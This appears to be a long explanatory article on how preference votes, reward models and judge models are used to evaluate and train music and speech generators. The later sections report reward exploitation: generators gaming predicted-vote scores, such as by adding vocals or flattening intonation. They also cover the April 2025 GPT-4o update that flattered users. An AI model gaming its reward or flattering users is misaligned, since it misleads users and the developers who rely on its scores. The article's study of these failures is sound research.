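Rare errors hardly affect a ranking. Suppose two voices are otherwise evenly matched, but one makes a serious mistake in one line out of a hundred and always loses the vote when it does. Its share of the vote falls from 50% to 49.5%, a drop of 3 to 4 Elo points, and distinguishing that from a tie would take about 38,000 direct votes. But a reviewer who checked 300 lines would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such mistake. One wrong dose in a hundred would disqualify a voice that reads medicine labels, yet a preference vote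 would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

Accuracy had the lowest of Askable Labs' weights, at 19%, and the firm suggests that this is because most models are already accurate. If so, accuracy seldom differed enough between two clips to decide the vote, and its low weight doesn't mean that listeners care little about it.

### What listening figures can add

Listening figures record what people do after the first impression, so they could show whether songs that win votes also get played. The available evidence compares plays with predicted votes rather than real ones. Across 106,401 tracks in a free music archive, TuneJury's scores had a correlation of 0.285 with play counts. The most-played tenth of tracks scored well above the least-played tenth, but the scores are a poor guide to how often any single track was played. Plays also depend on how long a track has been online and how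 well known the artist is.

*APEX* (2026) used a model that predicts how popular an AI-generated song will be. A rule that used only predicted likes to guess which of two songs would win a vote scored 0.518, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This could mean that likes and votes reflect different things, or that the model predicts likes badly for songs from generators not in its training data.

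Stream counts may reflect how a service presents AI music as well as whether people want to hear it, so they are hard to compare with blind votes. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service Deezer said that fully AI-generated tracks made up more than half of uploads on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and both practices probably reduce plays. Labels affected the preferences of Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's participants. For calming music, 41% preferred the AI track when its label was correct, compared with 72% when the label said a human had composed it.

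Fraud pushes the figure the other way. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and fraudulent streams are mostly useless as evidence of taste. If that rate still held and AI tracks had 2% of all streams, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up only about 0.3% of the total. Uploads are also a poor baseline, since new tracks by unknown human artists presumably get few plays too.

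Deezer could learn more by randomly assigning AI tracks and tracks by equally unknown musicians to the same playlist positions. Some listeners would see labels showing how each track was made, and others would find out only after listening. Deezer could then count how often people finished a track, saved it and played it again a month later. Repeat plays would be the most useful measure, because a skip or a single play may depend on little more than the first few seconds.

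### Where votes are most and least trustworthy

Votes are most reliable when an organiser wants to know which of two outputs a particular audience prefers, plays that audience clips like those it will hear in use, and finds a large lead. Neither an expert's opinion nor an error count can then override the result, because the organiser is measuring popularity. For example, once a separate test had ruled out voices that misread account numbers, a call centre could reasonably rely on its customers' blind votes about which voice they would rather talk to.

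Votes are least reliable for detecting rare errors, judging quality over long use, and deciding whether machines have overtaken people. That last comparison depends on which people the organisers recorded and under what conditions. An output can also win votes without being good enough. In Music Arena's April 2026 data, visitors answered "both are bad" in about a quarter of 674 contests, and a ranking based only on decisive votes leaves those contests out.

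## Models trained to predict the votes

A developer who wants to compare thousands of new songs can't ask listeners about every pair, but can instead use a reward model, which predicts how people would vote. TuneJury, which Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, is a good example because they published its design, data and errors in detail.

### From a vote to a score

TuneJury gives a clip a single score, based on the audio and the prompt that produced it. It first runs both through encoders, existing AI models that turn sound or text into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Two encoders together describe the audio with 1,536 numbers, and a third describes the prompt with 512. Kim and colleagues freeze the encoders, so training on votes doesn't change them. A small network then turns the 2,048 numbers into the score. It has about 2.8 million adjustable settings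 and trains in minutes on an ordinary graphics processor.

The network scores the two clips in a pair separately. The difference between the scores gives the predicted chance that A wins:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula that arenas use. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) describes it as the typical basis for a reward model. An arena gives each system a score, whereas TuneJury calculates a score for each clip from its sound, so it can rate a song that nobody has voted on.

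Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the votes. TuneJury uses the cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

Here y is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if she chose B and 0.5 if she called a tie.

If the network gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of −0.2, the difference is 0.8 and P is 0.69. The loss is then −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if she chose B. If she called a tie, the loss is 0.77. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, where it is 0.69.

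The computer then changes the network slightly to lower the loss. The change pushes on the difference in scores with a strength equal to the gap between y and P. A vote for A widens the difference with a strength of 0.31, and a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.69, so surprising votes change the network more. Over thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect whatever features of the audio tend to go with winning.

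### What the score leaves out

The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons. The Music Arena voter who chose a Celtic punk track, but complained about its style and praised the other track's lyrics, would contribute only a 1. Ma and colleagues asked their annotators to explain every vote, but left the explanations for future research. People will readily explain choices they never made, so leaving out reasons keeps some unreliable evidence out of training. But the network then gets no information about whether a clip won for its melody or its volume.

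The formula also treats mild preferences and strong disagreement alike. If 100 people compare the same two clips and 60 choose A, the total loss is lowest when P is 0.6, which means a score difference of ln(60/40), or 0.41. The difference is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 40 people strongly dislike it. An even split between devoted fans of each clip has the same effect as 100 ties. The network has no information about who is listening, so it gives a clip the same score for everyone.

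Kim and colleagues also drop contests where the voter answered "both are bad", so TuneJury's scores, like an arena's, don't show whether a song is good enough.

The training data determines whose preferences a model learns. Of TuneJury's 17,554 training pairs, 12,480 come from AIME, the study in which people aged 18 to 34 judged ten-second clips. TuneJury treats AIME's answers about preference and about the prompt as answers to the same question. Another 2,012 pairs come from MusicPrefs, whose raters never saw the prompts. The researchers made 2,491 more from SongEval, a collection of professional musicians' ratings, by pairing songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point. Only 571 come from Music Arena. According to Herremans and Roy, MusicRL's developers had about 300,000 preferences but kept them private.

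### How well TuneJury predicts votes

Kim and colleagues tested TuneJury on 2,035 untied pairs that it had not trained on. It scored the winner higher 70.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 67.4% on AIME, 71.8% on MusicPrefs and 90.8% on SongEval, from which the researchers had already removed the close calls. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how many easy pairs are in the test.

The predictions are more reliable when the two clips' scores are further apart. In the tenth of pairs with the smallest differences, the higher-scoring clip won 46% of the time, no better than guessing. In the tenth with the largest differences, it won 97% of the time, though many of those pairs came from SongEval. For differences of 0.73 to 0.95, which include the 0.8 in the example above, it won 71% of the time, close to the predicted 69%.

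TuneJury is much better at ranking systems than at picking between two clips, because errors on single clips largely cancel out in an average. Across the 13 sources of music in AIME, its average score for each source had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of votes that source won. This makes the model an inexpensive way to rank generators like those in its training data.

A version of the model that saw only the prompts was right 51.5% of the time, but the two clips in a pair normally share a prompt, so this version had almost nothing to tell them apart. Testing the full model on the audio with and without the prompt is more informative. The predictions differed on only 169 of the 2,035 pairs. On those pairs, the model was right 89 times with the prompt and 80 times without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

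Another test used PAM, a set of 500 clips that people had rated separately for musicality and for fit with a description. TuneJury's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the musicality ratings but only 0.25 with the ratings for fit. TuneJury is therefore a poor check on whether a generated song matches the request.

The PAM clips came from four older generators and a collection of real music. People rated the real music highest. TuneJury ranked the four generators in the same order as people did, but placed real music third, behind two versions of the generator MusicGen. Only one of its training sources, AIME, included real music, so it had few examples of how real and generated music compare. Although TuneJury predicts many votes correctly, its scores are therefore weak evidence about whether people now prefer generated music to real music.

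It also gives odd scores to unfamiliar sounds. White noise scored about −4, far below the −0.18 average for a sample of 20 real tracks, but a plain, high-pitched tone scored −0.07, slightly above that average. Scores also depend on clip length. The same eight real clips averaged −0.75 when cut to one second and −0.10 at ten seconds, so scores are comparable only between clips of equal length.

The more practical problem is that new generators keep appearing. TuneJury's training votes end in January 2026. Its accuracy was only 53.7% on 799 Music Arena votes from February and March, and 64.0% on 397 votes from April. The new contests may have been closer, but TuneJury also made wrong predictions about particular systems. It predicted a win for ACE-Step Turbo Continuous, a generator absent from its training data, in 74% of the contests that generator lost.

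Kim and colleagues tried to correct this by using new votes to estimate a fixed amount to subtract from each system's scores. With about 100 new votes, accuracy on other contests from February and March rose by about 5 percentage points. But the corrections didn't help in April. When the researchers estimated them from 30 of the earlier votes, accuracy in April fell to 61.1%. A developer who relies on a reward model will therefore need fresh votes to check it, and earlier corrections may no longer work.

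### How accurate a model could be

Even a perfect model of public taste would fail to predict some votes, because people disagree and sometimes click carelessly. Two of the TuneJury researchers estimated the limit by taking the blind test described earlier. One matched 19 of 30 Music Arena votes (63%) and the other matched 21 (70%). TuneJury matched 71.9% of the votes in the full set from which those 30 came, so it seems to predict a stranger's vote about as well as a person does.

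It may still have room to improve. If, in each pair, 79% of people preferred one track, two people would agree about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67), but a model that always picked the more popular track would match 79% of votes. If everyone agreed on a third of the pairs and opinion was evenly split on the rest, two people would also agree 67% of the time, but no model could match more than 67% of votes. If the researchers' tastes resemble the voters', their average of 20 matches in 30 is consistent with a limit anywhere from 67% to 79%.

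They agreed with each other on 26 of the 30 pairs, so their tastes may differ from the voters'. If so, a model trained on public votes could predict those votes better than they can. But if the voters were careless, no model can predict the resulting noise.

Thirty pairs are too few to settle any of this. The 95% confidence interval for the true match rate is 46% to 78% with 19 matches in 30, and 52% to 83% with 21. Measuring one person's rate to within 5 percentage points would take more than 300 pairs, and two colleagues from one project would still be a poor sample of listeners.

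The limit is somewhat clearer for CMI-Pref, the music comparisons from Ma and colleagues. Repeat judgements matched the original votes 75.2% of the time, so by the same reasoning the limit is between about 75% and 85%. Their best model reached 78.2%, so it may have little room to improve on that test.

### Labels written by an AI model

That model, CMI-RM, learned from a much larger set of labels, most of them produced by AI. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-Omni, a general AI model that can process audio, compare about 130,000 pairs of clips. They presented each pair in both orders and kept only the consistent answers, which left about 110,000 pairs. The order affected the judgements, as the same clips, one from each pair, won 52% of the musicality comparisons when they came first and 59% when they came second.

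The researchers trained CMI-RM on these labels first and then on 6,647 human judgements. In the first stage, they set the winner's target to 0.9 instead of 1 to keep the model from becoming overconfident in labels that might be wrong. Without this step, its loss on human votes could exceed 1.2, because it predicted the wrong winner with high confidence in some votes. A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

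The researchers also built CMI-RewardBench, which tests different models against the same human judgements. The table shows the share of votes each model predicted correctly. The CMI-Pref column covers only votes on musicality. The TuneJury results come from Kim and colleagues.

| Model | What it learned from | Music Arena | CMI-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongEval-RM | Professional musicians' ratings | 73.9% | 72.4% |
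| CMI-RM | AI labels, then human judgements | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| TuneJury | Human votes and musicians' ratings | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| CMI-RM, first stage only | AI labels | 64.3% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | No special training for this task | 59.6% | 60.4% |

CMI-RM has an advantage on CMI-Pref because it also trained on other votes from that collection. On Music Arena, where none of the three finished models has a clear lead, a version of CMI-RM trained only on human judgements reached 71.3%. Training on a few thousand human judgements worked better than training on 110,000 AI labels, although using both worked best. After training on human judgements, CMI-RM agreed with Qwen3-Omni on musicality only 63.7% of the time, so it isn't simply a copy of that model.

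CMI-RM gives each clip two scores, one for musicality and one for how well it follows the prompt. A developer can therefore tell whether a weak clip falls short musically or doesn't follow the prompt, which TuneJury's single score can't show.

Ma and colleagues used the two scores to study what decides votes in Music Arena, where visitors give only one overall verdict. They fitted a formula that predicts the vote from the differences in both scores. The weight was 1.23 for musicality and 0.20 for following the prompt. They conclude that musicality has an "overwhelmingly dominant" influence on what people prefer.

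The evidence is weaker than the weights suggest, because both scores are CMI-RM's own predictions and have a rank correlation of about 0.85. When two scores are this closely correlated, the formula can give nearly all the weight to whichever is slightly more accurate. The musicality score alone predicted 73.4% of votes and the prompt-following score alone predicted 69.7%, a much smaller gap than the one between their weights. CMI-RM may also be worse at judging whether a song fits its prompt than at judging musicality. A better test would ask Music Arena visitors to judge musicality and fit to the prompt separately, as well as give an overall vote.

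The two qualities may not be fully separable, because whether a track sounds musical seems to depend partly on what the listener asked for. A version of the model trained without prompts had 70.2% accuracy on musicality, compared with 75.6% for the version trained with them. The gap was largest when the prompt included a reference recording.

### Judge models for speech

A judge model compares outputs, often with a written explanation, so it seems to offer more than a score alone. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo and colleagues describe SpeechJudge, which was trained on people's preferences about how natural speech sounds. It has two versions, both built on a general audio model. One gives each clip a single score, much like TuneJury, and the other compares two clips and gives an explanation with its choice.

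SpeechCritic, which Huo and colleagues developed for translated speech, produces more detailed comparisons with far less human labelling. Given an English recording and two Japanese readings of the same line, it picks the better reading overall and also compares them on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, with ties allowed on each of these five criteria.

The researchers first tried using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce the labels. People had called a tie in 55% of judgements on the separate qualities, but Gemini did so in only 20%. To correct this, the researchers used 315 comparisons judged by people to find measurements that agreed with human verdicts, such as how much a reading's duration differed from the original's. They converted each measurement into the probabilities that people would choose A, B or a tie, and gave these to Gemini as hints it could override.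 On new pairs, the hints brought Gemini's tie rates 10 percentage points closer to people's and made its verdicts on the separate qualities more accurate, but made no detectable difference to its choice of overall winner.

Gemini then labelled more than 10,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train a smaller judge. The best version matched the listeners' majority on 73.9% of test pairs. Its accuracy was 85.9% when all three listeners had agreed but only 56.9% when they had split two to one. Many of its errors were therefore on pairs where another panel might well have chosen differently.

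In the first stage of training, the judge did better with about 80% of the machine labels than with all of them, possibly because it was copying Gemini's mistakes.

### What the explanations name

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* also uses its matched clips to test whether a judge's explanation identifies what changed its verdict. In the loudness test, the clips differed only in volume, so any explanation that cited better rhythm or intonation in the louder clip had to be wrong.

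In this test, the words "loud" and "volume" never appeared in one judge's explanations, and fewer than 1% of the explanations included a related term such as "level". Every explanation included general words such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality". When the clips differed in wordiness, three judges mentioned length in at most 3% of their explanations.

The judges' explanations mentioned repetition more often. When a clip played the same speech twice, 6% to 28% of the explanations from four judges mentioned it. One of these judges rejected the repeated clip 81% of the time when its explanation mentioned the repetition and 45% of the time when it didn't, so its explanations were somewhat related to its verdicts.

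SpeechJudge can describe a recording accurately and still draw a doubtful conclusion from it. It compared a neutral and a sad reading of "One two three, where is your breakfast" by the same human speaker, and gave the neutral reading 9 out of 10 and the sad one 2. Its explanation noted the sad reading's slower pace and noticeable pauses, but called the reading "highly artificial and robotic" and didn't mention that the speaker might be sad.

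A word search can miss an indirect description of loudness, and a model may respond to a feature that its explanation doesn't mention. People's explanations can also leave out what influenced their choice, as the shoppers who chose stockings by position showed. But a developer who reads that a voice lost because of its "prosody" can't tell whether to change the intonation or turn up the volume.

Training can make explanations somewhat better. Listeners compared explanations from two versions of SpeechCritic that had reached the same verdict. In 11 of 28 judgements, they thought the version with additional training gave better evidence from the audio, and in only one did they favour the other version. Detail can also make a mistaken verdict more convincing. In another comparison, listeners tended to prefer a version that wrote longer, more detailed explanations, but mainly when at least one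 verdict on an individual quality was wrong or both versions had picked the wrong overall winner.

### Shared biases and added biases

A judge model can share people's biases or have its own. To tell the two kinds of bias apart, Huo and colleagues compared five judge models with the human listeners in their matched-clip tests. A rate of 0.5 again means no preference.

| Difference from the other clip | People | Average of five judges | Range among judges |
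|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 0.612 | 0.578 | 0.541 to 0.616 |
| More words, same meaning | 0.547 | 0.707 | 0.570 to 0.846 |
| Happy, not neutral | 0.407 | 0.531 | 0.470 to 0.598 |
| Sad, not neutral | 0.217 | 0.403 | 0.328 to 0.555 |

Judges prefer louder clips, but no more strongly than people do. Most of the preference for wordier speech, however, seems to come from the models rather than from people. Only SpeechJudge's preference for it, at 0.570, was within the margin of error for people's. Length alone doesn't explain the preference for wordier speech, because the judges didn't favour a short clip when the researchers padded it with silence or repeated the words. Telling one judge to ignore length barely changed its preference, from 0.701 to 0.695.

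People tended to prefer the neutral reading to happy speech, although the evidence for this is borderline. The judges on average slightly preferred happy speech, with three of the five favouring it. Judges and people both marked down sad speech, but most judges did so less strongly. The human figures come from only 12 to 18 pairs for each feature, compared with 80 to 400 for the judges, so some of these differences may reflect the choice of pairs.

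The order of the clips also affected the judges much more than it affected people. In the test of wordier speech, SpeechJudge chose the second clip in 91.6% of its decisive comparisons, and two other judges tended to choose the first. VOICE-H raters chose the sample on the right 53.9% of the time. Huo and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so order doesn't explain the judges' other preferences. A developer who ran each pair only once could easily mistake an order effect for a difference in quality.

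The usual accuracy test can't reveal a bias that a model shares with its raters. If people vote for louder clips, a model that also favours them will predict more votes correctly, and removing the bias could make the model look worse. A bias that the raters don't share should lower accuracy somewhat, but a test on ordinary pairs won't identify the cause. Pairs of clips that differ in only one feature, such as loudness, can reveal both kinds of bias if people judge them too.

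A bias that several models share may come from something other than votes. SpeechJudge was trained on human preferences, yet it had the weakest preference for louder clips of the five models. Two of the others were general Gemini models that received only instructions for the task. To test whether votes caused a bias, a developer could collect votes on the same pairs twice, once at equal loudness and once at the original loudness, and train a copy of the model on each set. If only the copy trained on the original-loudness votes favours louder clips, it learned to do so from the voters, and equalising loudness before people vote would prevent it. If both copies favour louder clips, the cause lies elsewhere in the model, and equalising loudness for voters won't remove the bias on its own.

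## What happens when generators are trained on predicted votes

A reward model's biases do limited harm when developers use it only to rank finished songs. They matter more when developers use its scores to guide what a generator produces, because the output then contains more of whatever the model scores highly. If the predicted vote rises while other measures of quality fall, this is reward exploitation, often called reward hacking.

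### Five ways to use predicted votes

The simplest way to use predicted votes is best-of-N selection. The generator makes N clips for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user hears only the highest-scoring one. The generator stays the same, but each request takes N times as much computing.

A developer can also optimise a single output. Many audio generators start from random noise and turn it into sound in several steps. Software can calculate how a small change in the noise would alter the output's score, adjust the noise to raise the score, and repeat.

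Other methods change the generator itself. In expert iteration, the generator makes a large batch of clips, and the developer trains it further on the ones with the highest scores. In reinforcement learning, training makes clips with high scores more likely and clips with low scores less likely. Herremans and Roy describe the usual goal, which is to maximise

average score − β × drift

Drift measures how far the tuned generator has moved from the original. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the clips the tuned generator makes. The developer chooses β, and a smaller β permits more drift.

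Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of clips without needing a separate reward model. For each clip, let g be ln(new probability / old probability). The loss for a pair is then

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + exp(−β(g of winner − g of loser)))]

Before training, both values of g are 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. People can pick the winners, or a developer can save money by using a reward model instead.

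### Why selection magnifies a small bias

Suppose a fifth of a generator's clips have heavy reverb, and 55% of listeners choose a clip with reverb over an otherwise identical clip without it. A reward model that learned this exactly would add ln(55/45), or about 0.2, to the score of every clip with reverb. Suppose also that, apart from this effect, scores for clips from the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about right for some of the generators discussed below.

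In the vote, 45% of listeners chose the clip without reverb, but a program that always keeps the higher-scoring clip would never choose it over an otherwise identical clip with reverb. Most clips differ in other ways too, so the overall effect is smaller, but it grows with the number of candidates. Reverb appears in 24% of the selected clips when there are two candidates per prompt, and in 36% when there are 32.

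If the developer then trains the generator on those winners, and it reproduces their share of reverb, a second round of selecting the best of 32 raises the share to 56%. A third raises it to about three-quarters. The developer couldn't tell this from the rising score, because reverb accounts for only about 3% of the score gained in the first round.

In reinforcement learning, β controls the size of this effect. Training that fully reaches its goal multiplies the odds of reverb by exp(0.2/β). The share of clips with reverb rises from 20% to only 23% when β is 1, and to 36% when β is 0.25, the same share as selecting the best of 32 produces. When β is 0.05, it reaches 93%, although 45% of listeners would have chosen the clip without reverb.

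### What happened when TuneJury guided generators

Kim and colleagues tested best-of-N selection, which keeps the clip with the highest TuneJury score, on four music generators with 100 prompts. Choosing from 32 clips raised the average TuneJury score by about 1.0 for two versions of MusicGen, 1.2 for AudioLDM2-music and 2.0 for ACE-Step. The average could not have fallen, because the same score was used to select the clips.

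Other measures suggest that selection did little harm. The chosen clips matched their prompts slightly better for all four generators. On one measure of distance from real music, all four generators moved closer. On a second, three moved closer and one barely changed. On a third, both versions of MusicGen moved further away.

The next two experiments used stronger optimisation. In the first, the researchers optimised the starting noise for TangoFlux and SAO-small. In the second, they used a small generator, FluxAudio-S, to make 900 clips, then trained it on the best 90. They repeated this training at three learning rates, which set how much each step changes the generator. In the table, a lower distance means the clips as a group sound more like a set of 706 human-made tracks.

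| Generator | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux, optimised noise | −0.978 to 0.578 | 4.263 to 2.048 | 0.150 to 0.193 |
| SAO-small, optimised noise | 0.159 to 0.404 | 1.070 to 1.570 | 0.196 to 0.189 |
| FluxAudio-S, low learning rate | −0.262 to −0.096 | 1.758 to 2.051 | 0.092 to 0.111 |
| FluxAudio-S, middle learning rate | −0.262 to 0.107 | 1.758 to 2.041 | 0.092 to 0.120 |
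| FluxAudio-S, high learning rate | −0.262 to 0.154 | 1.758 to 2.427 | 0.092 to 0.116 |

TangoFlux started with a very low score and improved on every measure, and its score rose for all 100 prompts. SAO-small started with a higher score and gained 0.245 points, but its output became less like real music and matched its prompts very slightly less well. One explanation is that a weak generator can raise its score by fixing obvious faults, while a stronger one has fewer to fix.

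The evidence on SAO-small is thin, though. The researchers tested it on only 30 prompts, and its score rose on 19 of them. They also note that whether the distance rises or falls depends on the software version.

The trade-off between score and distance is clearer with FluxAudio-S. The middle learning rate raised the score more than twice as much as the low rate did, with about the same increase in distance. The high rate added only 0.05 to the score and more than doubled the increase in distance. These gains may be smaller on new prompts, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to make the training clips and to test the result.

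They also repeated the whole process at the low learning rate. The average predicted vote started at −0.262, rose to −0.096 after one round, then fell to −0.222 after two and −0.427 after three. Distance from real music kept rising, but this wasn't reward exploitation, because the predicted vote ended lower than it started. Each round repeated the same 90 clips about 900 times, which might damage a small generator however the clips were chosen. Training another copy on 90 random clips would have shown how much of the change was due to the reward model.

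A companion paper, *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports a clearer case of exploitation. The researchers gave a generator of instrumental music the TuneJury score of each training clip, then asked it for clips with high scores. When they scored the original recordings, vocals included, the generator added voice-like sounds to its instrumentals, because TuneJury's scores partly track whether a clip has vocals. Scoring only the instrumental part of each recording, with the other settings unchanged, reduced the distance between generated and real instrumental music from 0.515 to 0.337.

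### Why the effect on listeners is unknown

Kim and colleagues collected no new human votes for the TuneJury experiments, so the gains in score are only predictions. By the Bradley–Terry formula, TangoFlux's gain of 1.557 means listeners should choose the optimised clip about 83% of the time. For FluxAudio-S, the largest gain corresponds to about 60%. But optimisation searches for clips with high scores, including some that TuneJury overrates, so the true shares could be lower, even below 50%.

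Distance from real music can't settle the question either. *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to tune two music generators, using automatic scores for prompt match, production quality and musical consistency to pick the winners. After tuning, a standard measure of distance from real music rose from 2.70 to 6.47 for the smaller generator and from 4.96 to 11.26 for the larger.

Listeners still preferred both tuned versions. In tests with 100 prompts and five ratings per question, the tuned version's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points (±12) for the smaller generator and 17 (±10) for the larger. A generator can thus become more popular while becoming less like a reference collection. TuneJury's 706 reference tracks come from the Jamendo catalogue, and AIME's listeners had ranked Jamendo tracks below some generated music, so moving away from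 them doesn't necessarily make the music worse.

A listening test would have been inexpensive. If listeners prefer the tuned FluxAudio-S clips 60% of the time, about 200 independent votes would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

### MusicRL and later preference training for music

For *MusicRL* (2024), Google DeepMind put its MusicLM generator online and collected votes from users. Each user heard two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one, with no instructions about what to listen for. A reward model trained on these votes predicted only 60% of held-out votes, but after reinforcement learning with that model, the generator beat the original in 74% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

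A weak predictor can be useful because its random errors on single clips largely cancel out when training averages over a huge number of them, as they do when TuneJury ranks whole systems. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, so a good result in one listening test doesn't show that the reward model is unbiased.

The predicted improvement was also much larger than the one listeners reported. During training, the average score rose from −1.5 to more than 1.5, and a three-point gap implies winning about 95% of votes. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers tested a version from partway through training, whose score may have been lower, and because the raters were experienced listeners rather than the users who had awarded the trophies.

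MusicRL also showed early signs of over-optimisation. When the researchers trained only on a predicted rating of sound quality, the music's scores on the model of users' preferences began to fall after 10,000 steps. Training too long on predicted preferences sharply reduced how well the music matched its prompts.

The best version was trained first on sound quality and prompt match, then for just 1,000 steps on predicted preferences. It won 87% of decisive comparisons with the original and 62% of those with the version trained on preferences alone.

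Developers have since tried several sources of preferences. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate reward models for musicality, accurate lyrics and match with the prompt, all trained on human choices. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on about 2,000 pairs. Music experts ranked four versions of each song, and the developers kept the pair with the largest gap to avoid training on close calls, where another expert might well have chosen differently.

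In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained with scores from general audio models instead of human votes. The models scored clips on seven qualities, such as melody, rhythm and production. The researchers compared this with training on each of three specialised automatic scores, which estimate how well a clip matches its prompt, how musicians would rate it, and its audio quality. For the generator MusicGen-small, training on any one of these three scores raised that score but lowered at least one of the other two. Training on the seven-quality scores raised all three slightly.

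The result depended heavily on the judge. When prompted to rate all seven qualities together, one judge, Music Flamingo, gave them all the same mark on more than 98% of clips. Training ACE-Step on those marks lowered all three outside scores, but Music Flamingo's own marks rose on all seven qualities, so a developer watching only the training reward would have thought the music was improving.

Wang and colleagues tested their best version on seven listeners, who preferred it to the original in 36 of 52 judgements (69%). They assumed the judgements were independent in their significance test, but their interval allows for the same people and prompts appearing repeatedly. It runs from 48% to 89%, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

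### When accuracy rewards flatten a voice

*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an automatic measure of errors is a safer target than people's taste, using a Korean voice for call centres. The reward combined two automatic measures: how accurately a speech recogniser transcribed the voice, and how probable the generated sounds were according to a statistical model.

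The recogniser's character error rate fell from 2.90% to 2.20%, but the range of pitch narrowed until the voice was nearly monotone. The reward did not penalise this. When the researchers added a reward for resembling the target speaker, the speech often continued past the end of a line, and the error rate rose to 42.63%.

They also tried DPO with human votes. In each of three rounds, people compared 200 new pairs of clips, and the researchers trained the latest version of the model on their choices. Finally, 27 people cast 596 blind votes on which voice had more natural pitch and flow.

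| Version | Character errors | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Trained on accuracy | 2.20% | 754 |
| Human votes, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human votes, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human votes, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The 396-point gap between the first two versions means that listeners would choose the original about 91% of the time. This is the strongest case here for using felt judgements as a target. Listeners noticed at once that something important had gone wrong, even though the error count had improved, and their votes were useful without anyone having to define good intonation.

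The evidence that training on votes improved the voice is weaker. Shin and colleagues say the training restored the lost intonation, but they started from the original voice, not the flattened one. The first and third rounds scored below the original. The second scored 40 points above it, but with about 130 votes per system, chance could easily produce a lead of that size. All three rounds made more errors than the original.

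A call centre needs a voice that has lively intonation and reads account numbers correctly, so a sensible reward would combine votes with error counts. Shin and colleagues didn't test such a reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of training on approval involved a text chatbot's tone. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

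OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

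Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

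The evidence on both sides of that decision included felt judgements. The users were reacting to their own conversations, perhaps including some in which the chatbot had just agreed with them. The testers were paid to look for faults and knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. They couldn't say exactly what was wrong, but their unease was a reason to investigate before release, just as an expert's complaint about a voice can be a reason to test it properly.

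In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said that problems with a model's personality or honesty could now block a release even when user trials looked good. OpenAI published no figures on how much each change to the model had contributed to the sycophancy, so the thumbs ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

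Training for warmth can cause similar problems even without votes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that the trained models became less accurate and more sycophantic. Their training examples were replies rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve every factual detail and validate the user's feelings. The examples therefore weren't meant to teach false facts, but a model might learn to validate the user's beliefs as well as their feelings. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly tone alone made no significant difference to users, so the risk seems to come from what a model says after it has been trained to sound warm.

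### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Combining several rewards has the best support because it has been tested with listeners, who preferred MusicRL's combined version to the one trained on preferences alone. Ziv and colleagues found that rewarding only prompt match made the rhythm less steady, while adding rewards for production quality and musical consistency made it steadier than the original generator's. They kept only pairs in which the winner was better on all three scores, so that a high score on one couldn't make up for a low score on another.

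Combining several rewards doesn't correct a bias they share. If the models for musicality and sound quality both favour louder clips, adding their scores strengthens that preference. The GPT-4o update also shows that adding a signal can weaken a better one. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review, notes that researchers often combine rewards but rarely mention reward exploitation explicitly, so a lack of reported problems is only weak evidence that combined rewards avoid it.

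Removing an irrelevant feature before scoring takes fewer resources, but it can only correct a bias that developers have noticed. Scoring only the instrumental part of each recording worked for TuneJury's companion generator, and developers could equalise loudness in the same way.

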